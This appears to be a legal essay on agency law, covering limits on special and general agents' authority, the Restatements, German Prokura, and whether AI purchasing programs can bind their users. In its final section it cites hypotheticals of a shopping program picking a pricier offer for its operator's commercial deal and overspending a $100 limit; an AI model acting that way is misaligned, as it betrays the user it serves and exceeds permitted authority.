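In the credit case, a father told a shop that his son could "buy goods for $50 on 30 days time", billed to the father. He paid the first bill, for $27, and refused the second, for $51.25. According to Pollitt, the appeal judges in 1904 held that he had authorised only one purchase. His words could also be read as a limit on each purchase, or on the amount owing at any time. The second purchase exceeded the son's authority on all three readings, though on the last two by only $1.25. Pollitt thought the numerical limit was the better reason for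 the decision.

The dispute continued after that ruling. Justice Scott (1905), in *Cohen v. Mincoff*, explained that the sellers had failed to prove that the father authorised a sale to his son. At the second trial, one of the sellers changed or expanded his testimony to fill the gap, and the trial judge dismissed the claim. Scott doubted the new testimony but ordered a third trial because a jury should have decided whether to believe it. The case is therefore rather weak support for strict limits on the number of purchases.

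Judge Oliphant (1932) reached a harsher result in the bond case, *Barrett Co. v. Globe Indemnity Co.* A company had supplied materials for a road in the New Jersey borough of Bellmawr, and the builder still owed it $2,372.95. The company sued the insurer whose agent, Ellis, had signed the bond guaranteeing payment. The claim was far below Ellis's $15,000 limit, but the supplier recovered nothing because the bond itself exceeded the limit.

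Oliphant thought someone should have checked Ellis's authority, since the words "attorney in fact" marked him as a special agent. Nobody had attached his power of attorney to the bond, and the borough had dealt with the insurer only through Ellis. The insurer did not know about the bond and had received no premium for it. Still, Ellis had used the insurer's seal and written to the borough on the insurer's letterhead, which might have reassured many people. The supplier would also have found it hard to check, since the borough and the builder had arranged the bond.

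An English court had taken a similar view of signatures in *Atwood v. Munnings* (1827). An agent had accepted a bill of exchange "per procuration", meaning on somebody else's behalf. The court said a careful person would have asked to see the agent's authority before taking the bill.

### When only part of the deal is unauthorised

When a contract exceeds a limit, courts have usually held the principal liable for the amount within the limit only if they could separate the authorised part from the rest. In an Indiana case of 1876, the principal had authorised a promissory note for $350 and the agent signed one for $475. The court refused to enforce any of it, because signing the note was a single act.

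Some transactions can be divided into authorised and unauthorised parts. In an 1859 Vermont case, an agent with authority to buy half of the hay in a lot bought all of it. The principal paid for half and successfully refused to pay for the rest. Courts have also struck out unauthorised guarantees that agents inserted in deeds, while upholding the rest of the deed.

Pollitt adds that when judges called the excess "void", they really meant that the principal could reject it. The principal could still ratify it.

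A few courts excused small or favourable departures from an agent's instructions. In 1919, a Georgia court held that a principal was bound by a special agent's purchase from a person the agent had been told to avoid, because the difference was not material. In New Hampshire in 1844, a man who had lost a prisoner told his agent to offer a reward for information that might lead to an arrest. The agent instead offered the reward for an arrest. The court made the man pay, reasoning that he had received more than he asked for. These decisions are hard to reconcile with strict pursuit, but they are sensible when the change could not have mattered to the principal.

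### Written authority and the principal's own words

A seller who has seen a written authority may rely on it without checking with the principal. Justice Scholfield stated this rule in *Harris v. Simmerman*, an Illinois case about payment for a safe. The principal is liable if the agent keeps within the power "as exhibited to the public", even if private instructions narrowed that power. If a customer writes to a seller, "please let my assistant have the brown pair at up to $150", but privately tells the assistant to stop at $100, she must still pay if he agrees to $140.

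The exception protects a seller only on the terms that the document states. In an 1891 New York case, landowners had given their agents a document that fixed the price per acre but none of the other terms of sale. The court held that the buyers had to find out whether the rest of the contract matched the agents' further instructions. A forged document is not enough for the exception to apply, but a Massachusetts court held in 1821 that a person who had relied on one could still use other evidence to prove that the principal had given the authority. Digitally signed mandates may be a modern form of written authority.

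A principal who presents the agent as unrestricted must also accept the consequences. Brewster, the fur buyer, set no price in his letter to Sorrel, so Sorrel could reasonably assume that the agent was free to agree on one. The New York landowners, by contrast, had fixed one term and left the others unfinished. The distinction is not very clear, so a principal who wants a limit to count would do well to write it down.

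### Limits and bargaining instructions

*Hatch v. Taylor*, a New Hampshire case of 1840, complicated the rule. A horse owner had authorised an agent to sell or exchange one or two horses, and had perhaps told him not to split a matched pair. The court distinguished a limit on the agent's authority from a private instruction about how to use that authority. A sale that breaks a limit does not bind the principal, but one that ignores a private instruction can. The court left the jury to decide which kind of order the owner had given.

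The distinction is hard to apply to prices. A private instruction, in this sense, is one the principal does not intend the other side to hear. Most price ceilings fit this description, since few buyers want a seller to know the most they would pay. But a private instruction is also supposed to leave the agent some discretion, and an agent told to pay "at most $100" has no discretion to pay more.

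Pollitt preferred to treat any definite figure as a limit. He criticised the first Restatement for using price to illustrate a similar distinction, because price is the most important part of a bargain. He also complained that *Hatch* would make it difficult for a principal to bargain through an agent. If an agent privately authorised to pay up to $100 can bind the principal to pay $140, the principal must either reveal the ceiling or risk paying more. The court in *Pedigo* distinguished *Hatch* and held the agent to the $100 minimum.

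The wording of the instruction still matters under Pollitt's approach. "Pay at most $100" is a limit, while "try to get them for about $100" is probably advice about bargaining, so paying $110 might well be within the agent's authority.

### Why sellers bear the risk

Asking the principal often costs little compared with the loss it prevents. Bellmawr was about to rely on a bond for more than $21,000, and one letter to the insurer could have revealed the $15,000 limit. But a shoe shop might spend more on calling customers than it would lose on unauthorised sales. And a seller can't ask the principal if it doesn't know that the agent is acting for one.

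Principals can also prevent mistakes by telling sellers about the limit. This is easy for quantities and dates, but disclosing a maximum price weakens the principal's bargaining position. Hamilton ended his letter about the hogs with "Keep this to yourself". According to Offutt, Bell agreed to a price of $4.90, which Offutt would have had little reason to accept if he had known that Hamilton would pay $5. A seller who knows the principal can avoid this problem by asking only whether the agent may agree to the proposed price, because the principal can answer yes or no without revealing the ceiling. This makes the duty to inquire fairly reasonable for large purchases from a principal who is easy to reach.

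The rule also reflects how little a seller can infer about an agent's other powers from one errand. Pollitt thought that apparent authority usually depends on some continuity in the dealings, so a special agent would rarely have it. In a 1906 Illinois case, Kuecks had sent furniture to Crawford to sell for a 15 per cent commission. Crawford ordered two sewing machines in Kuecks's name, and Kuecks did not have to pay for them. Selling furniture for Kuecks was poor evidence that Crawford had permission to buy sewing machines on Kuecks's account.

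This reason for protecting the principal is weaker when the agent buys the right thing at the wrong price. A shop that knows a customer has sent her assistant for a particular pair has some reason to think he is authorised to pay the label price. Similarly, the insurer in the bond case had authorised Ellis to issue bonds of this kind, but only smaller ones.

A North Carolina court gave another reason in 1883, saying that without the duty to inquire, principals would be "at the mercy" of their agents. This is somewhat overstated, since a principal who has to pay can sue the agent, just as a seller who loses can. The question is who should bear the risk that the agent cannot pay, and the principal at least chose the agent.

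### The $140 shoes

If the assistant orders the $140 pair on the customer's account from a shop that knows her only through the assistant, she owes nothing unless she ratifies the purchase. She does not owe even $100, because the pair was sold at a single price and she had not authorised any separable part of the purchase. She also cannot insist on having the shoes for $100.

The shop cannot rely on having asked the assistant whether his employer minded the price, because it had to ask her. If she had told the shop that he could choose and agree whatever price he liked, she would have to pay.

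The result is less certain if she told the shop only that he was coming for the brown pair. A strict court would say that the shop knew he was on a single errand and should have asked about the price. One could argue, as in the case of Brewster's furs, that her silence left the price to him. Under the 2006 Restatement's test of apparent authority, the shop has a good argument if $140 was the marked price, because she sent him for those shoes and did not tell the shop about a limit. Its argument would be weaker if he had agreed to pay $140 for a pair marked $95.

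The American Law Institute's 1958 Restatement had a separate section on special agents, § 161A. A court that follows the 2006 Restatement, which replaced it, would instead look for actual authority, apparent authority, estoppel or ratification. If the shop had heard nothing from the customer, the court would usually reach the traditional result that the customer is not bound.

The customer's position is worse in practice if the assistant has already paid the $140 with her money, because she has to get it back. An 1849 Mississippi case gives her some support. A buyer sent an agent to a court-ordered sale to buy land in one numbered section, but the agent bought land in another. He paid a third of the price in cash and gave a bond for the rest. The buyer rejected the purchase at once and sued to cancel the bond and recover the cash. The court ruled for the buyer, although one judge would have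 let the seller, the state, keep the cash because it had acted in good faith. If the assistant paid the shoe shop by card, the card's rules might determine who gets the money first.

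## Limits the seller cannot see, and the dispute over the distinction

A seller who deals with a general agent can usually ignore limits the principal kept private. If a shop owner tells the manager never to buy sugar, and a wholesaler who doesn't know this sells the manager ten sacks, the owner will generally have to pay. The owner would have a much better chance of avoiding payment if the buyer had been sent on a single errand. Lawyers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether the kind of agent explains this difference.

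### The stranger's point of view

Barnes and Oldham, in *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority*, trace the rule to English cases of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. In 1790, Justice Buller said that a general agent's acts bind the principal, but that an agent appointed for one purpose, with limited power, cannot bind the principal by exceeding that power. Four years later, Lord Kenyon held that a principal who had ordered Bengal raw silk did not have to accept silk of the wrong type. Buller's reason was that nobody should be able to bind another person against that person's will, but a general agent who disobeys a private order also binds the principal against the principal's will.

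Lord Ellenborough, who became Chief Justice in 1802, gave a better reason by considering how the transaction looked to an outsider. In *Whitehead v. Tuckett* (1812), a Bristol grocer had often bought and sold sugar through a firm of Liverpool brokers, and had sent them letters about prices and terms. The grocer argued that the letters limited the brokers' power. Ellenborough pointed out that the letters also told the brokers to get the best terms and to sell only to "safe men". If every such phrase were a limit, the grocer could reject any sale that turned out badly. Ellenborough asked "in what a perilous predicament would the world stand" if secret letters could undo a broker's contracts, and held the grocer to the contract.

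In *Pickering v. Busk*, decided in the same year, a Hull merchant bought a parcel of hemp and had it transferred into the name of his London agent, Swallow. Swallow sold it, and the merchant could not get it back from the people who then had it. Ellenborough said that strangers can look only to the parties' acts and the outward signs of ownership, not to what a principal privately tells a broker. Barnes and Oldham credit this judgment with giving apparent authority its name. The case concerned a single parcel, so even at the start, the principle that protects outsiders from secret limits did not depend on a long series of dealings.

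The protection has limits. According to Pollitt, a seller must make inquiries even about a general agent if the contract is very unusual or there are signs that the agent is acting for someone other than the principal. Parsons adds the case of a ship's captain, who is the owners' general agent for signing bills of lading (receipts for cargo). Courts held that the owners were not liable when a captain signed for goods nobody had put on board. Parsons explained that owners are responsible for the appearance of authority they create, but not for an agent's false statement that a particular act falls within it. However, New York decisions had made principals pay for improperly issued bills, and the first Restatement's drafters later debated those decisions.

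### Watteau v. Fenwick

All these sellers and buyers at least knew they were dealing with an agent, or with someone who commonly acted as one. *Watteau v. Fenwick*, which an English court decided in December 1892, went further. Humble ran a beerhouse called the Victoria Hotel in Stockton-on-Tees. He had transferred the business to a firm of brewers, who kept him on as manager, but his name stayed on the licence and on the sign over the door. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, and were to supply everything else themselves.

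According to Justia's *Watteau v. Fenwick*, the brewers had forbidden Humble to buy cigars on credit. He did so anyway from Watteau, who trusted Humble alone and had never heard of the brewers. When Watteau found out that they owned the business, he sued them. The trial judge awarded him £22 12s. 6d. for cigars, which such a house would ordinarily sell, and for Bovril, a beef extract, but nothing for the other goods he had supplied.

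The brewers appealed and lost. Justice Wills held that a principal is liable for acts "within the authority usually confided to an agent of that character", whatever limits the two have privately agreed. The brewers had argued that they never presented Humble to Watteau as their agent. Wills thought that if this were a defence, a secret limit would defeat the seller's claim whenever the principal stayed hidden. He compared the brewers to a dormant partner, who shares in a firm but takes no visible part in it. Such a partner cannot use a private agreement with the active partner to avoid the firm's ordinary debts.

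Judges and scholars have doubted the decision ever since, because it is hard to say what made the brewers liable. Humble had no actual authority to buy the cigars. He had no apparent authority either, on the usual definition, because Watteau did not believe Humble was anyone's agent. Critics also object that Watteau received a windfall, since he had relied only on Humble's credit but gained a second, richer debtor. English courts have distinguished the case without overruling it, and a British Columbia appeal court refused to follow it in 1990.

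The windfall objection is weaker than it looks, because a seller who discovers a hidden principal can normally sue that principal for purchases the agent was allowed to make, which is just as much of a windfall. If Humble had bought mineral water from Watteau on credit, hardly anyone would have objected to the brewers paying for it. The brewers had arranged for Humble to look like the owner and took the benefit of the business, so it seems fair that their secret order about cigars should make no difference, at least for goods that such a business ordinarily buys. But "usual authority" is only a name for this result, and Wills did not fully explain why a seller who relied only on Humble should be able to recover from the brewers.

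### Inherent agency power

American lawyers had the same difficulty when they began drafting the first Restatement in the 1920s. DeMott's *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* reconstructs the argument from minutes of the drafters' meetings. In August 1928 the drafters considered a man who manages a grocery business for its owner, with orders never to buy sugar. He goes to a seller who has never heard of the business, says he is authorised to buy sugar for the owner, and buys some. Floyd Mechem, the Reporter, thought the owner was not liable, but Warren Seavey and two other advisers disagreed.

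The drafters then changed the facts so that the manager ran the grocery in his own name, as Humble had run the hotel. This time all the advisers thought the owner should pay. Two of them reasoned that the owner had in effect told the world that the manager had an owner's powers. Seavey preferred a much broader principle, under which whoever controls a business and benefits from it should pay for its foreseeable consequences, including an agent's disobedience.

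The group called the cases that did not fit actual authority, apparent authority or estoppel "the third bottle". Mechem resisted treating them as a separate ground of liability because he thought it would interfere with principals' rights. He died that December, and Seavey took over. The Restatement of 1933 made the owner liable in both sugar cases, but the third bottle did not get a formal name until 1956. Mechem's son Philip, who disliked the idea, suggested "anomalous agency power", but the members chose "inherent agency power".

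Crespi (2005), in *The Proposed Abolition of Inherent Agency Authority*, describes how the second Restatement (1958) used inherent agency authority. Section 8A defined it as a power that comes "solely from the agency relation" and exists to protect people who deal with an agent or are harmed by one. Section 161 applied it to contracts by general agents. If the seller knows that there is a principal, the principal is liable for acts that usually accompany the agent's authorised business, even if the principal has forbidden them, as long as the seller reasonably believes the agent is authorised and has no notice to the contrary. Sections 194 and 195 dealt with hidden principals such as Humble's brewers.

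The label mattered under these rules because Section 161 covered only general agents, and a comment to it gave special agents a much narrower inherent power. The drafters justified the rule partly by fairness to sellers and partly by convenience. They thought employers as a class gain when sellers can assume that an employee has the usual powers, because otherwise a seller might have to telephone head office about every order.

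The drafters also compared the principal's liability under § 161 with an employer's liability for accidents that employees cause at work. This comparison worried critics, including Steven Fishman, whose 1987 article Crespi discusses. A pedestrian hit by a delivery van had no chance to check the driver's instructions, but a seller can question an agent before choosing whether to deal with them. Fishman feared that courts would start holding principals liable on almost any contract connected with an agent's job. He admitted that they had not done so in the nearly thirty years since 1958.

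### What replaced it

The third Restatement, of 2006, dropped inherent agency power. One of several reasons DeMott gives is that the doctrine could bind a principal to a seller who had good reason to know that the agent lacked authority. In *Menard, Inc. v. Dage-MTI, Inc.* (2000), the Indiana Supreme Court used the doctrine to hold a company to a contract that its president had made without authority. By DeMott's account, the other side knew from earlier dealings that comparable transactions had needed the board's specific approval, and the company had done nothing since to widen the president's powers. The decision in effect required the company to keep reminding people of a restriction they already knew about.

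Another reason is that the phrase did not justify anything. Saying that a principal is liable because the agent has an inherent power to make the principal liable only restates the result. It may be right to hold both an employer liable for a road accident and an owner liable for forbidden sugar, but probably for different reasons.

DeMott also argues that Seavey needed the doctrine mainly because the early Restatements took too narrow a view of how a principal communicates with sellers. They did not define "manifestation", and in 1956 Seavey opposed letting apparent authority arise merely from placing someone in a job. On his view, therefore, an owner who appointed a manager and said nothing to suppliers had manifested nothing to them. The 2006 Restatement takes the opposite approach. Under its § 1.03, quoted in Wade's *The Double Doctrine Agent* (2007), a person can manifest assent through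 words or "other conduct". According to the comment on that section, the state of mind of the person who observes the conduct is what matters. Appointing somebody to a post that usually carries certain powers is such conduct.

This answers a difficulty Fishman noticed in his own proposal to widen the term. If appointing a manager is a manifestation, the private order not to buy sugar might seem to be part of it. But the two have different audiences, because suppliers can see that the shop has a manager but cannot see the order he was given.

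A broad idea of manifestation still does not explain *Watteau*, because a seller who knows of no principal cannot infer anything from the principal's conduct as a principal. Under a separate rule in § 2.06(2) of the 2006 Restatement, a hidden principal cannot rely on instructions that reduce the agent's authority below what a seller would reasonably have expected if the principal had been disclosed, so Humble's brewers would still lose. DeMott bases the rule on the seller's reasonable expectations, which arise from the arrangement the principal set up.

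Crespi, who studied the drafts, supported the change. He expected it to produce the same results in all the important types of case, but warned that a court determined to make principals pay for everything could stretch apparent authority and estoppel just as easily. He is probably right, although the new rules at least direct the court to what the seller could reasonably believe.

### Prokura: a power fixed by statute

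German law avoids much of this argument by fixing the scope of some commercial powers in advance. Under the German Commercial Code, the owner of a commercial business can expressly grant *Prokura* and must enter the grant in the public commercial register. Section 49 authorizes the holder to carry out every kind of transaction, in or out of court, that running a commercial business involves. The main exception is selling or mortgaging land, which requires a further express grant.

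Section 50 makes restrictions on this power ineffective against third parties, including restrictions to particular transactions, kinds of transaction, circumstances, periods or places. An owner can limit Prokura to one branch only if the branches trade under different names. If Humble had held Prokura, Watteau would not have needed to show that beerhouses usually buy cigars, because the power covers the business of commerce in general. The brewers could still have dismissed Humble or sued him for disobeying. Courts make an exception when the third party conspires with the agent, or when it should have been obvious that the agent was abusing the power.

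This gives sellers a great deal of certainty but exposes owners to more risk. The code lets owners reduce that risk by granting the power to two people who must act together. Most employees who buy for a German business do not hold Prokura, however. Section 54 deals with a lesser commercial power, which can cover a whole business, one type of transaction or individual transactions. It extends to whatever that business or transaction usually involves, and further restrictions affect only third parties who knew or should have known of them. The code therefore applies the same test to a regular buyer and to an employee sent to make one purchase, which suggests that a legal system can manage without a separate rule for special agents.

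### The case against the distinction

American critics had reached a similar view by the early twentieth century. Parsons observed that courts increasingly treated the distinction as "altogether subordinate" to a more basic principle, that a principal is responsible after giving the agent sufficient authority or justifying the other party in believing that the agent had it. Richard Powell, who revised a standard textbook on agency, called the distinction "meaningless and confusing". A 1907 note in the *Michigan Law Review*, which Pollitt quotes at length, gave the fullest argument.

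The note begins with the fact that every agent is limited, either by instructions or by the nature of the job. This is a good objection to the courts that called an agent special merely because he could buy only for cash. It is a weaker objection to the definition in the early Restatements, which depended on whether the agent's service was continuous. Under that definition, a shop manager with twenty restrictions still differs from a person sent out to buy one horse.

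The note then divides limits into open and secret ones. A limit the seller knows about protects the principal whether the agent is general or special. Mussey, for example, could not ignore the $2,000 limit in Pierce's written power to run a bookselling business. Few people have disputed this part of the argument.

The note's disputed premise is that secret limits do not bind a seller who deals with a general agent, and that "the same is true of the special agent". This is wrong as a description of the cases. In the Philadelphia auction case, the buyer's limit on his broker was secret, and the innocent seller still lost. The premise is defensible only if it is restricted to principals whose own conduct made the agent's authority look wider than it was. The auction buyer had done nothing to give the seller that impression, but Brewster's letter to the fur seller did, so Brewster had to pay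 even though his agent had come for a single purchase.

The note concludes that the principal is liable only for acts within the agent's real or apparent authority, so the label is irrelevant. It objects to the claim that hidden limits fail *because* the agency is general, not to a court's working out what the "general agent" of a telegraph company can normally do. With the qualification about secret limits, this conclusion is mostly right, but it overlooks implied actual authority, where the label is also useful. Pollitt quotes a 1923 New York decision in which the court said that a general agency carries "large incidental powers" and a special agency very few. An agent who runs a shop may reasonably infer that he can hire a van or replace a broken scale, while someone sent to buy one sack of flour has less reason to think so.

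### Pollitt's defence

Pollitt replied that the critics were describing the law they wanted. Teachers and textbook writers had given up the distinction, but practising lawyers still believed in it, and judges still said that people who deal with a special agent must ask the principal about the agent's authority. He considered the risk of not asking about a general agent's authority "almost negligible". If courts impose this duty only on sellers who deal with special agents, the two labels have legal consequences. He also hoped clearer labels would reduce the "vague and incoherent" use of "apparent authority".

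His evidence is extensive but less conclusive than it seems. He mainly studied cases that the American and English digests had indexed under general and special agency, so naturally the judges in them used those words. He also took the courts' stated reasons at face value. A judge may blame a seller's loss on the failure to question a special agent's authority, even though the seller would have lost anyway because the principal had done nothing to suggest that the agent had authority. And the courts that applied the duty to ask to every agent did not distinguish general from special agents in this way.

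A good way to test his claim is to look for cases where the duty of inquiry and the seller's reasonable belief give different results. In the auction case, the seller loses under both. The result is also the same under both for Shepherd, the regular cotton buyer who broke a private price limit, because cotton sellers had no reason to suspect the limit existed.

They may give different results for the New Jersey insurance bond. Without the label "special agent", the court would have had to consider whether the insurer's seal and letterhead made it reasonable to rely on Ellis's signature, and it might have decided that they did. The duty of inquiry probably decided the case, which supports Pollitt's claim that the distinction affected results. It is less clear that the distinction improved them. A court can consider the size of the bond and the ease of writing to the insurer when it decides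 what was reasonable, without first deciding what kind of agent signed.

### The labels today

The 2006 Restatement mostly agrees with the critics. It acknowledges that many cases refer to general and special agents, but a comment to § 2.01 states that the labels "matter less than the underlying circumstances" that lead courts to use them. DeMott notes that some advisers to the first Restatement already held this view. Frederick Green told the 1928 meeting that the distinction mattered only as evidence of an agent's position, and Judge Beach doubted that it marked any real dividing line.

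Courts continue to use the older vocabulary, though it often makes little difference to the outcome. DeMott cites a 2013 decision in which the Washington Supreme Court considered a title insurer's responsibility for its general agent's unlawful but then customary business practices. The court reached the same result under the second and third Restatements. Some state codes also preserve the terms. California's Civil Code defines a special agent as an agent for a particular act or transaction and calls all others general. Georgia's code goes further. Under § 10-6-50, private limits on a general agent's authority do not affect people who deal with the agent unless they know of the limits, while people who deal with a special agent for a particular purpose should examine the agent's authority.

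In Georgia, the distinction is still a rule of law. Under the 2006 Restatement, it survives as evidence of what a seller may reasonably believe, which seems a better use for it. An agent who works for somebody continuously usually leaves signs that sellers can see, such as a job title, a desk in the principal's office or a year of paid invoices, while a person on a single errand leaves very few. The old rule for special agents so often produced a sensible answer for this reason, but it could go wrong when a principal had written a letter like Brewster's. An agent's general authority can also be misleading evidence, because the seller may have seen none of those signs.

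### A forbidden item on the grocery bill

Suppose the customer who lets her assistant spend $400 a month on household supplies also tells him never to buy bottled water. He has ordered from the same grocer for a year, and she has paid every bill. One week he adds $35 of bottled water to the usual order. Her instruction was clear, so he has no permission to buy it, but she almost certainly has to pay the grocer for it.

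Section 161 of the second Restatement would reach this result because the assistant is a general agent and households commonly buy water. Under the 2006 Restatement, he has apparent authority because her year of payments gave the grocer good reason to think he could order ordinary groceries. If a court treated every limited agent as special, it might expect the grocer to ask her first, but the grocer would then have to ask about each item in every delivery, which would defeat the purpose of having someone else do the shopping. The same reasoning applies to the monthly limit, since the grocer cannot see what the assistant has spent elsewhere.

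The grocer's position is much weaker if the order is strange. A request for $350 in gift cards from a man who has only bought food and detergent should prompt the grocer to call the principal. The grocer also loses if the principal had sent back an earlier case of water and explained why, because the grocer then knew about the limit.

A shop that has never dealt with either of them is in the same position as the sugar seller in Mechem and Seavey's first example. If the shop only has the assistant's word that he buys for her household, she would not have to pay under the 2006 Restatement, even though he is as much a general agent there as at the grocer's. A grocery manager can point to the shop he runs, but a household buyer usually has no visible post.

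The case is hardest when the assistant has always bought from the grocer in his own name and the grocer has never heard of her. Read literally, § 2.06(2) makes her liable if a grocer who knew about her would reasonably have expected her regular buyer to be able to order water. But *Watteau* concerned a business that its owners had presented as somebody else's, and a court might hesitate to treat a private household the same way.

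If the grocer knows who she is, she can avoid the problem by sending a message that says "no bottled water".

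## Whether a purchasing program can hold authority

So far, the assistant who buys the shoes and groceries has been a person. American law regards a program as a tool of the person who uses it, so an AI purchasing agent given the same instructions is not legally the customer's agent. She generally has to pay for what she orders through it. The legal effect of the limits she sets is less clear, because a tool has no authority to exceed.

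### Programs as instruments

Under § 1.04 of the 2006 Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent. "Person" includes companies and other bodies with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe obligations. Comment e to that section, quoted in Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (2026), states that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way nobody expected, its user is in the same position as someone whose machinery has broken down. Kleinberger's definition of agency supports the same conclusion, because it requires a person or entity on each side and the consent of both.

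This rule depends on legal capacity, so better software will not change it. Unlike a company with no staff, a program that finds the best price in seconds cannot be an agent, because it cannot own money or be sued. However, the comment's sentence about instrumentalities begins with "at present", which suggests that the drafters thought the law might change.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) tested the rule from the seller's side. Air Canada's website chatbot described a discount that the airline's policy did not allow, and a passenger relied on the chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger compensation. The claim was for careless misstatement, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot could make a contract.

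### What the electronic-contracting rules settle

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe the program as a tool. Under § 14, two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms, and a program and a human can also form one. A customer therefore cannot avoid an order merely because she was unaware of it when her program placed it.

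Section 14 does not settle whether a particular order is hers. That depends on § 9, which attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person". This works well when the program buys the right shoes for $90. When it pays $140 against a $100 limit, the customer can say that the order was not her act, and the shop can say that she set the program running. The federal E-Sign Act has the same gap, since it upholds a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The comments to the uniform act favour the shop, because they make the user of a tool generally responsible for its results. But they also anticipate programs that learn and act autonomously, and leave courts free to adapt the definition of an electronic agent to them. (A separate rule, § 10, lets a user undo some errors.)

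The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) deals more directly with unexpected actions by automated systems. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for international trade law, and its model laws bind nobody until a country enacts them. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. Under article 8, however, the other party cannot rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

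If the shoes carry a $140 price tag, article 8 probably doesn't help the customer, because the shop has no reason to suspect a mistake, as it would if the order were for 140 pairs. It is harder to say what a user can reasonably expect from a system that may respond differently to the same instruction given twice. If the system's provider has warned that it makes mistakes, a seller could argue that the customer should have expected almost anything. It is also unclear who "uses" a shopping system that one company hosts and someone else instructs.

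### Whose knowledge counts

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide how to assess knowledge when two programs had traded with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, to apply if the program lacked market data. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices. The exchange's software began closing some customers' positions automatically, and B2C2's program sold them ether at the fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,000 bitcoin for about 300 ether.

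Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. No human at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. He had not written the fallback price to exploit somebody else's error, so the majority upheld the trades. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning the circumstances, and he considered the mistake obvious.

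The majority's approach made sense because the programs were deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. The court could therefore reasonably rely on the programmer's knowledge. That approach works much less well for an AI purchasing agent, whose developers have never seen the customer's instruction and cannot predict every order. The trial judge had noticed this difficulty and left open how the law should treat an artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own. For a shopping program, the user's knowledge probably matters most, since she at least knows what she asked for. Mance's test may be even more practical because it does not require anyone to have known anything at the time.

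### The argument for borrowing agency rules

Some scholars would apply agency rules to programs by analogy, without pretending that programs are people. Chopra and White made an early, detailed case for this in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). The argument has three premises, some stronger than others.

One premise is that the user delegates a choice. A customer who tells a program to keep her household supplied does not know what it will buy, just as she would not know if she had hired a person. The premise is weaker for narrow tasks. If she tells Amazon's assistant to buy a chosen item at a target price, she has made nearly every choice herself, and the program does little more than place the order when the item reaches that price.

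The system must also interpret the principal's instruction. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare implied authority with a familiar problem in computer science, the impossibility of listing in advance everything a system should and should not do. In their example, a principal asks for a document to go by overnight mail but does not name a carrier, so whoever carries out the task has to choose one. Developers try to solve this problem with "value alignment", training a system to act consistently with human values, but this does not always give a clear answer. A real shopping program bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees, and Riedl and Desai point out that after an outbreak of bird flu, a buyer has to weigh a high price against going without a staple food. A human assistant would face the same uncertainty.

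The last premise is that sellers rely on signs of authority. This is often untrue of AI purchasing agents today, because sellers may not know that one is involved. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) quotes Meta's engineers as writing that Muse's web browsing "will appear as your activity". A shop that sees an ordinary customer session believes it is dealing with the customer herself, so it forms no belief about anybody's authority. The estoppel rule in § 2.05 fits this situation better than apparent authority, since it depends on whether the seller believed the purchase was on the customer's account. The premise would become more accurate if programs identified themselves and showed sellers a signed mandate.

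If all three premises hold, the customer, the program and the shop are in much the same position as the parties to the older cases, and a court has good reason to ask the same questions. The court need not find that the program is conscious or give it rights.

### What software cannot do

The main objection is that a program lacks almost everything agency law assumes an agent has. It cannot consent to act for someone, owe loyalty, hold a reasonable belief or pay damages.

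Of these, consent is probably the least important to a seller. An agent's consent explains why the agent owes duties to the principal, but a shop's claim under apparent authority depends on what the customer did and what the shop believed, so even someone who never agreed to be an agent can have apparent authority. Section 2.03 was presumably written with human impostors and former employees in mind, but the reasons for protecting the shop do not depend on the agent being human.

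Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, which is more of a problem for a program. A court could instead ask what a careful person in the program's place would have understood from the instruction. That test would work tolerably well for "at most $100". It would be harder to apply to "keep the household supplied", because a human assistant draws on years of watching what the family eats, while the program may have far less information or far more.

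Asking what a careful person would have understood does not settle questions of loyalty. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for less than $500. The program finds it at $450 and $425 and chooses the $450 offer because the company that runs it has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty, and the user could sue. The program owes no such duty, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. Because the order is within the user's limit, no test of whether the program exceeded its instructions would catch the problem.

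The inability to pay damages also has practical consequences. Riedl and Desai suppose that the principal in the mail example allows $100 and the agent spends $150. They explain that a human agent who had no authority for the overspend would owe the extra $50, and that this threat of liability is one way the law keeps agents in line. The threat has no effect on software. However, the objection is weaker for contracts with sellers, because a person's power to bind somebody else has never depended entirely on being able to pay. Agency law has long allowed minors to act as agents, although they often cannot make binding contracts for themselves. Slaves in ancient Rome made contracts that bound their masters, although the slaves had no legal personality.

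One answer to both problems is to treat the company behind the program as the agent. Wu argues that the provider, not the code, can hold delegated authority and exceed it. A company can consent, owe loyalty and pay. But a provider may never have agreed to act for each customer, and could say that it merely supplies software, as the maker of a web browser does. The strength of that argument should depend on what the provider does. A company that ranks the offers, takes commissions from sellers and places the orders looks much more like a buyer's agent than a browser maker does.

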